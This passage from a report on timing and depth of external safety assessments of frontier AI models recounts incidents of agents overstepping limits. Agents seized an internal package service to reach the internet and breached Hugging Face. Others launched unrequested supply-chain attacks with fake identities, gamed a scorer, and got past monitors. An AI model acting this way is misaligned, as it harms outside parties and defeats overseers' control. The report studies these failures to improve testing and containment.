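| Prototype testing | Working prototypes, model versions with and without safeguards, and staff who can answer questions | The architecture, the filters' training data and the rules |
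| Testing the release candidate | The full set of safeguards, set up as customers will encounter them | Settings, who gets access, and the release date |
| Monitoring and paid reporting after release | The live product, records of flagged use, and a way to report flaws | Filters, accounts and access, although nobody can take back answers that attackers already have |

A design review can start before anyone has built anything. Reviewers look for a single weakness that would defeat every layer of protection, and for optimistic assumptions about what attackers can't do. In May 2025, UK AISI published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Before testing starts, a developer can use the example to work out what evidence it will need. But documents describe the intended design, which may differ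 from what the company runs. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that reviewers who can't test a system will be worse at finding new ways to attack it than people who can.

Outsiders can also help build a mitigation. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on a classifier that detects nuclear misuse, and reports that early data from real conversations suggests it works well. An agency like this has knowledge that an AI company would struggle to get elsewhere. But people who helped design a safeguard may share the assumptions behind it, so someone else should try to break it.

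### Repeated testing in 2025

Two company accounts from September 2025 describe prototype testing in unusual detail. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. AISI had roughly two months before the agent's release in July and three before GPT-5's in August, though the work wasn't tied to either launch.

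OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI switched off some safeguards during testing so that AISI could examine the others separately.

After each attack, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI tried again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforces its rules, and others led it to train the classifiers further. Tests of the whole product were especially useful because they revealed configuration errors that let harmful material bypass moderation. A team that tested only the classifier would probably have missed these errors.

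Anthropic worked in a similar way with AISI and CAISI. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two government teams tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, before it deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that testing continued after deployment. The teams could see the classifiers' scores during testing and were in daily contact with the company at critical times.

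They found several weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed. Anthropic decided that patching this one jailbreak wasn't enough and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. This is the best example of why prototype testing is useful, because a company would probably be very reluctant to redesign its safeguards in the week before a launch.

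Neither company says how many rounds there were or makes clear which repairs it had finished by each release. Both were also describing their own success. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), credits CAISI's work with concrete improvements. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI reports AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger, but neither company published measurements from before and after the work, so outsiders can't tell how much stronger the safeguards became. That December, the UK government reported that safeguards were improving but that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

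### A final version that nobody could verify

Assessors who have spent months on prototypes know where to look for subtle flaws, but they may have picked up some of the designers' assumptions. For the release candidate, a developer should ideally bring back the same team and add a second one that hasn't seen the design. Both teams need to test the full set of safeguards, because a filter that worked as a prototype can fail if someone connects it to the product incorrectly.

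A test at this stage can fall short, as one did in April 2026 with GPT-5.5. OpenAI had built up its cyber safeguards over several earlier models and added new protections for this one. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that AISI developed a universal jailbreak with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

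OpenAI also hired other outside testers, and reports that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had found and verified. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed those particular weaknesses, but weaker evidence about new attacks, since AISI had found a new attack in less than a working day.

A developer could avoid this problem with fairly little effort. When assessors receive the final version, they should first try a few old attacks that it ought to block and a few ordinary requests that it ought to answer. If either check fails, the developer can correct the setup that afternoon. The plan should also include spare days for a second attempt, since the developer may change the safeguards right up to launch.

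The same system card shows why readers need to check what each outside assessor tested. SecureBio evaluated GPT-5.5 for a week with the model's biological content filters turned off, which was the right way to measure its abilities. SecureBio did not systematically test whether the safeguards could withstand jailbreaks, and said it was uncertain whether they would stop a highly motivated user. A reader who saw only SecureBio's name in a list of assessors might have assumed it had tested the safeguards systematically.

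### What a run of failed attacks can show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail. If each attempt independently has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. A filter that lets through 1% of attacks would therefore still pass this test about 5% of the time, so testers can say with 95% confidence only that the filter lets through less than about 1% of attacks.

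If a filter stops all of n independent attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Even a 1% failure rate could be too high, since someone who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

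Real attackers learn from each refusal and change their approach, so their attempts aren't independent, and the 301st may be much more likely to work than the first. Once they find a universal jailbreak, it can work on nearly every request, and they can pass it on to other people. The failure rate can therefore go from almost zero to almost 100% without any change to the filter. If AISI had stopped testing GPT-5.5 after five hours, it wouldn't have had a finished universal jailbreak to report.

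The testers' attempts may not be independent either, for instance if they send 300 versions of the same idea. When the developer changes the filter, the old count doesn't apply to the new version.

For Fable 5, Anthropic reported hours of testing instead of attempts. An outside bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The rule of three also applies to hours if discoveries come at random and at a steady rate. With none in 1,000 hours, the rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours. Fifty equally skilled attackers working 40 hours each would put in 2,000 hours in a week and could find as many as six universal jailbreaks.

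Testers also differ in skill. The bounty hunters found nothing, but Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. An hour of AISI's testing was evidently much more productive than an average hour of the bounty, so adding their hours together would be misleading.

It is more useful to report how much skilled effort an attack took and whether the developer would have noticed. Anthropic thinks nobody can prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. OpenAI's 2025 work with AISI offers some evidence that this is possible. By the end of the most intensive period, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system, and set off many moderation flags while developing them. OpenAI had turned off account bans so that testing could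 continue. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding, although this depends on OpenAI connecting the flags to one person and responding in time.

### Monitoring and paid reports after release

Some flaws turn up only once the product is in use. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but after more work, its experts in cybersecurity and AI built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

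So a flaw found late isn't always hard to fix. These flaws needed only a quick repair, whereas the jailbreak that CAISI and AISI found in Anthropic's classifiers led to a redesign. But customers are exposed until someone finds the flaw, so a fast repair doesn't make up for poor testing before release.

Bug bounties bring in far more people than a developer could hire as assessors. In Anthropic's experience, public programmes produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex, subtle attacks. OpenAI started a bounty for GPT-5.5's biological safeguards in which participants, who join by invitation or application, must solve a series of challenges with a single jailbreak strategy. This is a sensible way to look for the most serious flaws, but a bounty that accepts only universal jailbreaks may miss a method that gets just one dangerous answer.

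The developer also has to watch for attacks that nobody reports. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Assessors who review such monitoring need a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations and a record of how quickly staff responded. A developer also needs outside tests of the monitors it uses on its own staff's work with models, and these tests can't wait until a public release.

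New safeguards can also fail by blocking too much. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers cautious, so they sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model and sometimes stopped harmless ones. It planned to narrow them after launch. That would help researchers, but each change would produce a classifier the earlier assessors hadn't tested. Before release, the developer should decide how large a change would require new outside testing.

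Larger changes came very quickly for Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), the model was shut down only days after its public release, although pre-launch testing by the US government, AISI and others had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic (2026) later said it had responded to an export-control directive with new safeguards, and called for a shared industry standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. This suggests the dispute was at least partly about how well the original safeguards worked. A shared standard would help, because a government that knows testers found no universal jailbreak still doesn't know how much harm a narrower one could do.

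### The costs of starting early

Early testing can waste assessors' time because developers abandon some designs. As an invented example, suppose a prototype test takes two weeks and has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, and finding the flaw early saves ten weeks of repairs. If the developer is certain to keep the design, the test saves three weeks of repairs on average. If the developer keeps only half of its designs, the average saving is 1.5 weeks, which is less than the two weeks the test takes. In this example, the test is worthwhile only if the developer keeps at least two-thirds of its designs.

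A design review takes much less time than prototype testing, so it makes sense for any design the developer is seriously considering. The developer can save prototype testing for designs it has mostly settled on. A prototype test is still useful if the developer abandons the design because the testers broke it.

Sharing sensitive details is the more difficult problem. Assessors may hold a full description of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and an unprotected version of the model. All of these would be valuable to an attacker, and each additional organisation that holds them is another place to steal them from. The Frontier Model Forum advises giving assessors only the minimum information they need. But OpenAI found that deep access helped AISI discover failures that ordinary attackers would have had much more trouble finding. Withholding the details may reduce the risk of theft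 but leave those failures for someone else to discover.

Testing a model outside the company also brings risks. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later traced an unsanctioned attack to Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards. By October, the institute had made its test environment more secure but said some work remained.

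A developer can limit these risks by sharing details in steps. People who review a design need to see the safety argument but don't usually need the exact filter settings or an unprotected model. Prototype testers do need that access, so the developer should check their security before giving them anything. Once the testers have a working jailbreak, the developer should fix the weakness quickly, because a leak from either organisation would give attackers a method that works.

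## Where the model will be used, and by whom

An assessment has to finish early enough for the developer to act on it before the model can do harm. The Frontier Model Forum lists deployment context among the factors that should affect when assessors come in and how deeply they test. One way to apply this is to count backwards from the day exposure begins.

If assessors need two weeks to run their tests and three days to report, and the developer needs ten days to fix what they find, the work has to start 27 days before exposure begins. For Claude Mythos Preview, that means March 11 if exposure is counted from the public announcement on April 7, or January 28 if it is counted from February 24, when Anthropic's staff began to use an early version widely. A developer that plans around the public announcement accepts that its own staff and systems will be exposed to the model for weeks without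 the assessors' results.

### Five kinds of deployment

| Context | When exposure begins | Whether the developer can reverse it | Who could cause harm | What to assess first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | When the model first gets tools on the company's network, possibly during training | Mostly, if staff can find and stop every copy | The model itself, thieves, careless staff | Containment and monitoring |
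| Limited release to vetted users | When the first outside account opens | Access yes, but not what users have already learned or built | Vetted users, anyone who steals their accounts, the model itself | Dangerous capabilities, and how the developer vets users |
| Public access through the developer's servers | On launch day | Access yes, but not answers already given | Anyone, including organised attackers | Safeguards against misuse, on the release candidate |
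| Agents with tools and internet access | When an agent first connects to outside systems | The developer can stop the agent, but not undo what it has sent or changed | The model itself, and people who plant instructions for it to read | The whole product, including permissions and monitoring |
| Downloadable weights | When the developer publishes the files | No | Anyone with suitable hardware, including people who retrain the model | Capabilities with the safeguards removed |

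A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. The developer's filters run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy, and anyone with the weights can weaken refusal training by retraining the model. Assessors should therefore try retraining it themselves before the developer publishes the weights. They should also leave a wide safety margin, because better ways of using the model will appear later and the developer can't withdraw it. A developer that offers the model through its servers first will learn how people use it, but only with the safeguards in place.

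A late test is more useful when the model stays on the developer's servers, because staff can change a filter or close an account within hours. Limiting the release reduces the number of malicious users, but vetted users often get fewer safeguards, because filters that stop criminals also block security researchers. This leaves fewer barriers if the model itself does something nobody asked for.

Agents can also harm people who have never used the product, such as the owner of a website that an agent visits. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 were partly in the product around the model, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed them.

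Internal deployment seems the easiest to reverse, but a developer may have to find many copies of a model. After the incident described next, OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving one family of research models. Six days later, it found and shut down another checkpoint.

### An attack that began inside a test

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The test measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its August technical report that it left out its usual cyber safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet.

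OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an internal service that supplied software packages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded private code. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

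The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. An assessment scheduled before public release would therefore never have happened. Even OpenAI's safety review before internal deployment might not cover a prototype that stays in research.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, also took part in the attack. METR had noticed that Sol cheated unusually often, which was a relevant warning, but it hadn't tested the network on which OpenAI would run the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that most outside evaluations have this limit, because assessors usually reach a model through an external interface and never see the developer's internal systems.

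OpenAI had plenty of warning. On May 8, an agent in a training run couldn't open the files it needed and tried to reach the internet through the package service. By May 26, other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed some of the activity. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cyber test, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

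The package service failed on July 4, and responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with new restrictions and resumed cyber tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

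### What an earlier assessment could have changed

The incident is strong evidence that release day is too late a deadline for some assessments. It is weaker evidence for adding another capability test before internal use, because the agents got out during a capability test. OpenAI first needed someone to check the environment, the tasks and how staff responded to alerts.

The tasks would have been the easiest part to check. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A methodology reviewer could have flagged them from past results before any new runs.

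OpenAI and METR describe the agents' aims somewhat differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents wanted to find solutions online. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could pass anyway. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would have left much of the motive in place. METR's team spent six days on site and hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither account is a check on the other.

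Someone studying the training run might also have noticed the problem. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded these attempts because they led to a correct result. In the training-run assessments Apollo Research proposes, assessors would look for patterns like this.

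OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight. An alert also doesn't help if staff let the run continue, as they did on June 27. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An outside assessor could test that rule by triggering an alert without warning and timing the response.

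Developers train far more models than they release, and outsiders can't assess each one before anybody uses it. But many models run in the same environment, so one good assessment of the environment can cover all of them for a while. That assessment stops being reliable once the models improve, because a network that contained last year's models may not contain this year's. A large rise in a model's cyber scores should therefore prompt a new check of the containment, even if the developer doesn't plan to release the model.

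### Releasing in stages

People who favour staged release can reply that no early assessment will find everything. A developer that starts with a few users and adds more as evidence builds up will learn about real use while mistakes are still small.

Releasing a model to vetted users before the public can reveal a problem while it has caused few incidents. Suppose a model does something harmful and unrequested once in every 10,000 tasks. If vetted users run 1,000 tasks a day, the expected number of incidents in 30 days is three, and by the rule of three, the chance of at least one is about 95%. If the public runs 10 million tasks a day, there will be about 1,000 incidents on the first day. Staging works well in this example because each incident is small. It is a bad way to find problems when a single incident could be a disaster, because it relies on incidents happening.

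OpenAI used a form of staging for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cybersecurity level. It first delayed parts of the model's development and release while strengthening its protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, September 3, describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The tightest limits therefore applied to what most people could do with the model. *Path to Astra* had said that advanced cybersecurity work would be open at first to a small group of testers, with access then expanding through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive use.

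This arrangement was sensible because most users didn't need Astra's most dangerous abilities, and the company could observe a small group more closely than the general public. The company also expected its safeguards to block some legitimate work at first, and planned to adjust them as it learned.

But the plan doesn't state what evidence would justify expanding access or reversing the expansion. Without such a rule, the developer may move to the next stage just because the date has arrived. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to a first month without observed problems among friendly users, who have little reason to attack the safeguards.

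Staging a rollout by the number of users can also miss the main source of risk. Only a few people at OpenAI used the research model that attacked Hugging Face, but its July experiments involved tens of thousands of agents across several models. A first stage should therefore limit how many agents run at once, which tools they have and what they can reach, as well as who has an account.

A developer that releases a model in stages still needs an early assessment. The developer can leave some questions for later, such as how often a filter blocks honest customers. But it needs to know before the first stage whether an agent will attack outsiders, because that stage already exposes them to the agent.

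### AISI's test of Astra with its classifiers off

Before OpenAI released Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack targets it had not been asked to attack. The test ran entirely in simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. These were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust. Astra also created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers.

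AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

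In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. In one, based on the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without avoiding another. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's comparison would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in AISI's simulation.

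Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the system card described AISI's findings at launch, although the announcement left them out. OpenAI could therefore consider the findings before release, but people who read only the announcement wouldn't have known about them.

The 29.2% doesn't estimate how often the released model attacks anyone. Most customers' tasks look nothing like AISI's simulation, and the classifiers might block a task like this one before the model got far. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. The figure depends on skill as well as willingness, because it counts only completed attacks.

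The test does show how effective the safeguards need to be, though nobody has published what share of attacks they actually stop. In the same scenario, they would have to stop about 78% of Astra's attacks to bring its rate down from 29.2% to Sol's unprotected 6.3%. To get below one run in a thousand, they would have to stop 99.7%.

A classifier that is good at catching malicious requests may not be equally good at catching an agent's own misconduct, because the user's request may be innocent and a single step, such as opening an account or posting a comment, can look ordinary. OpenAI also runs monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. These are better suited to the problem, but they have limits. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring,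 it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during simulated sabotage. The tests don't show that it would do so unprompted.

OpenAI has some encouraging evidence about safeguards of this kind. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, it ran the models with the instructions and software that accompany its coding product, and their tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. These results are the company's own and concern earlier models in a different scenario.

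Repeating AISI's scenarios with the production safeguards on could settle much of this. A second repeat should use the settings that vetted testers receive. The original result matters most for these testers because they can use abilities that OpenAI withholds from ordinary users. If the attack rate remained high with their settings, careful vetting wouldn't help much, since the attacks didn't depend on a malicious user.

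### The test environment as a deployment

AISI had good reason to keep the Astra test inside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents acted against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in July. The institute ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents live internet access, partly so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

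In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm.

Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate doesn't reliably predict how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

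The agents used internet access that AISI had deliberately given them. None broke out of the institute's sandbox, the closed environment that separates a test from other systems. AISI had judged this access acceptable with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI adds that the task named the networks the agents were allowed to attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible by permitted means. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

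Anthropic had disclosed a similar problem with its Claude models in July. Help Net Security reports that the models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, after a misconfiguration left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. CyberScoop reports that a private cybersecurity tester had also disclosed unsanctioned actions on the open internet.

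In response to AISI's disclosure, an OpenAI spokesperson said the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use, according to Scientific American. That is true for customers, but assessors routinely run models with their safeguards off. Anyone the agents can reach is exposed from the first run, so containment has to be ready by then. An Anthropic spokesperson called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments, which would be more useful.

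### What to check before handing over the model

Both the developer and the assessor should be able to answer the following questions before an assessor receives a weakly safeguarded model:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Can agents reach the internet, directly or through a shared service? | OpenAI's agents got out through an internal package service |
| Can one run leave messages, accounts or files for another? | Agents at both OpenAI and AISI built on each other's work |
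| Can agents solve each task by permitted means, and do the instructions state what is off limits? | Impossible or badly specified tasks contributed to both incidents |
| Is someone watching the run live, with authority to stop it? | OpenAI let a run continue after an alert, and AISI's agents were active over four days before anyone noticed |
| Can staff find and stop every copy quickly? | AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, while OpenAI was still finding a related checkpoint days later |

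Written answers aren't enough, because all these organisations believed their arrangements were adequate. The assessor should first run the environment with a weaker model or with the classifiers on, and have security staff try to break out of it. The first runs with safeguards off should be few, and someone should watch each one. If the environment belongs to another company, as it did in Anthropic's case, someone has to check that company's settings too.

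Tighter containment makes a test less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, so cutting it off may lead assessors to underestimate a model. AISI's more recent work suggests that this loss of realism is often tolerable. In a test published in December 2026, AISI turned off internet access and asked models to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so closed testing was enough to find a large difference between models.

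In AISI's test on a hardened cyber range, a setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network. The error made the task easier and the result harder to interpret, though it didn't put outsiders at risk. Checking the environment before a test therefore makes the results more reliable, as well as protecting the public.

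A simulated internet, like the one in the Astra test, preserves some realism without putting anyone at risk, although a model may recognise it as fake. The assessor should use live internet access only for questions it can't answer with a closed network or a simulation. Even then, it can usually download the necessary tools in advance or allow connections only to a short list of sites. If the assessor can't contain a version of the model without safeguards, the developer should provide the version with safeguards until the assessor can.

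## How much access, information and time assessors need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the depth of an assessment into access to the model, information about it, and time. An assessor who gets the model without its safeguards may still know little about how the developer trained it, or may have only four days to finish.

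### What each kind of model access allows

With black-box access, assessors send the model requests and read its answers, but can't see the computation that produces them. They usually connect through an API, an interface that lets their software send thousands of requests automatically. Charnock and colleagues also count access to earlier checkpoints, the model's raw written reasoning and a helpful-only version as black-box, since assessors still see only what the model writes.

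A helpful-only version isn't trained to refuse, but filters can still block its answers, so assessors need a way to switch the filters off. They also need the ordinary version with its filters on, because they can't use the helpful-only version to test whether the safeguards work.

Even then, assessors can try only a tiny share of what users might type. A model could have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a certain trigger, and assessors who never guess the trigger won't see it. Charnock and colleagues say black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks.

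Grey-box access gives assessors a limited view inside the model and lets them fine-tune it on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompting missed, but it can also teach the model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. This distinction matters less if attackers could also fine-tune the model.

Assessors with grey-box access can also make scores more precise by using log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions, and the model's probability of choosing the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. If assessors record one answer per question, each result has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the model's choice. The standard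 error of the score is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. Log-probabilities show the model's probability of answering each question correctly, so using them removes that randomness and reduces the standard error to √(0.0833/100), or about 2.9 points. Assessors who record single answers would need 300 questions to match this.

With black-box access, assessors could get close to the precision that log-probabilities give by asking each question many times, if they had the time and budget. Log-probabilities also help less when a model reasons at length before it answers, because its final choice depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

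With white-box access, assessors can read and change activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They can also choose what the model is rewarded for during fine-tuning, and inspect its filters separately. They can use activations to train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns that accompany, say, dishonest answers. Probes might help assess models that recognise they are being tested without writing this down, as GPT-5.5 may sometimes have done.

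The evidence for white-box testing comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues found no case, as of January 2026, of outside assessors trying it on a closed one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that testing through an API alone can miss some systemic risks. That is probably right, but nobody has shown how much more outsiders would find in a frontier model by examining its internals.

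### What assessors need to know about the model

Assessors benefit from information about the training data, how the developer set up the model, the results of the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. Some of this information is easy to share and prevents simple mistakes. For example, if a model won't answer a dangerous question, the system prompt may show that the developer told it not to.

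For each kind of information, Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI made a minimal disclosure by confirming that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. With a description of OpenAI's methods, METR could have judged whether the two sets of tests were comparable. With full transcripts, it could also have looked for mistakes in OpenAI's tests.

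A developer's plans can be worth sharing too. When Apollo tested the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a description of the planned safety training would have helped it give more useful advice.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
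|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning and a switch for the filters | System prompt, topics covered in training, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Tool settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
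| AL3 | White-box | A breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a deployment decision that depends on the result |

The paper also suggests AL3 when privacy tools can make white-box access safe.

It makes sense to use the deepest assessment when a decision depends on it. The boundaries between the other levels are vaguer, because the paper doesn't define how a significant jump differs from a step change, and a developer may not know which it has until the tests are over. The level therefore has to be set provisionally, using readily available evidence such as benchmark scores, and the agreement should let assessors ask for more access, information or time if early results are surprising.

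The paper is also inconsistent about time. It describes assessors at AL1 as having "minimal time", but its table gives them at least 20 business days, the period the EU's code of practice gives as appropriate for most model evaluations. Many real assessments are shorter than that, so they don't reach even the lowest level.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but places raw reasoning and the system prompt at AL2. A developer that promises "AL1 access" could therefore mean two different things, so a contract should list each item instead of relying on the label.

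Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. Companies have offered several of its components before, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities, which makes the claim plausible. But their paper doesn't identify an assessment that had all of AL2's components at once.

### What fits into one week, three weeks or 20 business days

Deep access is wasted if assessors don't have time to use it. To fine-tune a model, they have to prepare examples, train the model, rerun the tests and check that the training hasn't damaged it in other ways. A team with only a few days also can't make much use of thousands of pages of internal reports.

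Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer with a tight deadline can partly compensate by giving assessors more information or deeper access. For example, assessors need fewer samples if they can see log-probabilities. But this works only for tools that save time, and most grey-box and white-box methods take more time. Charnock and colleagues also warn that access, information and time don't appear to be substitutes for one another.

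As an invented example, suppose an assessor needs ten business days: two to connect a model and check the setup, five to run its usual tests, and three to read transcripts and write up the results. With only five days, the assessor has to drop half the work and will probably read fewer transcripts. With 15, it has five spare days to repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. With 20, it may have time to write a small new test for something odd it noticed in the first week.

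| Window | What assessors can usually do | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | Run existing tests and look for obvious weaknesses | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo and UK AISI each had for less than a week |
| Up to three weeks | Run more existing tests, but rarely design new ones | METR's usual evaluation, which takes at least one to two weeks |
| 20 business days | Adapt or build tests, fix faults and repeat runs | None identified |
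| Two months or more | Attack safeguards, wait for repairs and attack again | UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 |

The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's system card. Apollo saw low rates of deception in this model but was concerned that it might have recognised the tests. To investigate that, assessors would want to rewrite the scenarios, compare checkpoints or look at activations, and a week is too short for most of this work. The short window probably kept Apollo from fully interpreting its result, although more time might not have been enough either.

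Short tests can still find serious problems. UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, so a week can be enough to prove that a safeguard fails.

Nobody has measured how the number of findings grows with time, and 20 business days is an arbitrary threshold. It gives assessors only one more working week than a three-week allowance. Whether they can ask for an extension may matter more than that extra week.

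Charnock and colleagues also report that no company appeared to have given outside assessors more than 20 business days. UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer, but it tested safeguards and wasn't tied to a launch. Long assessments seem easier to arrange when they don't hold up a release.

### Leaks, staff time and delay

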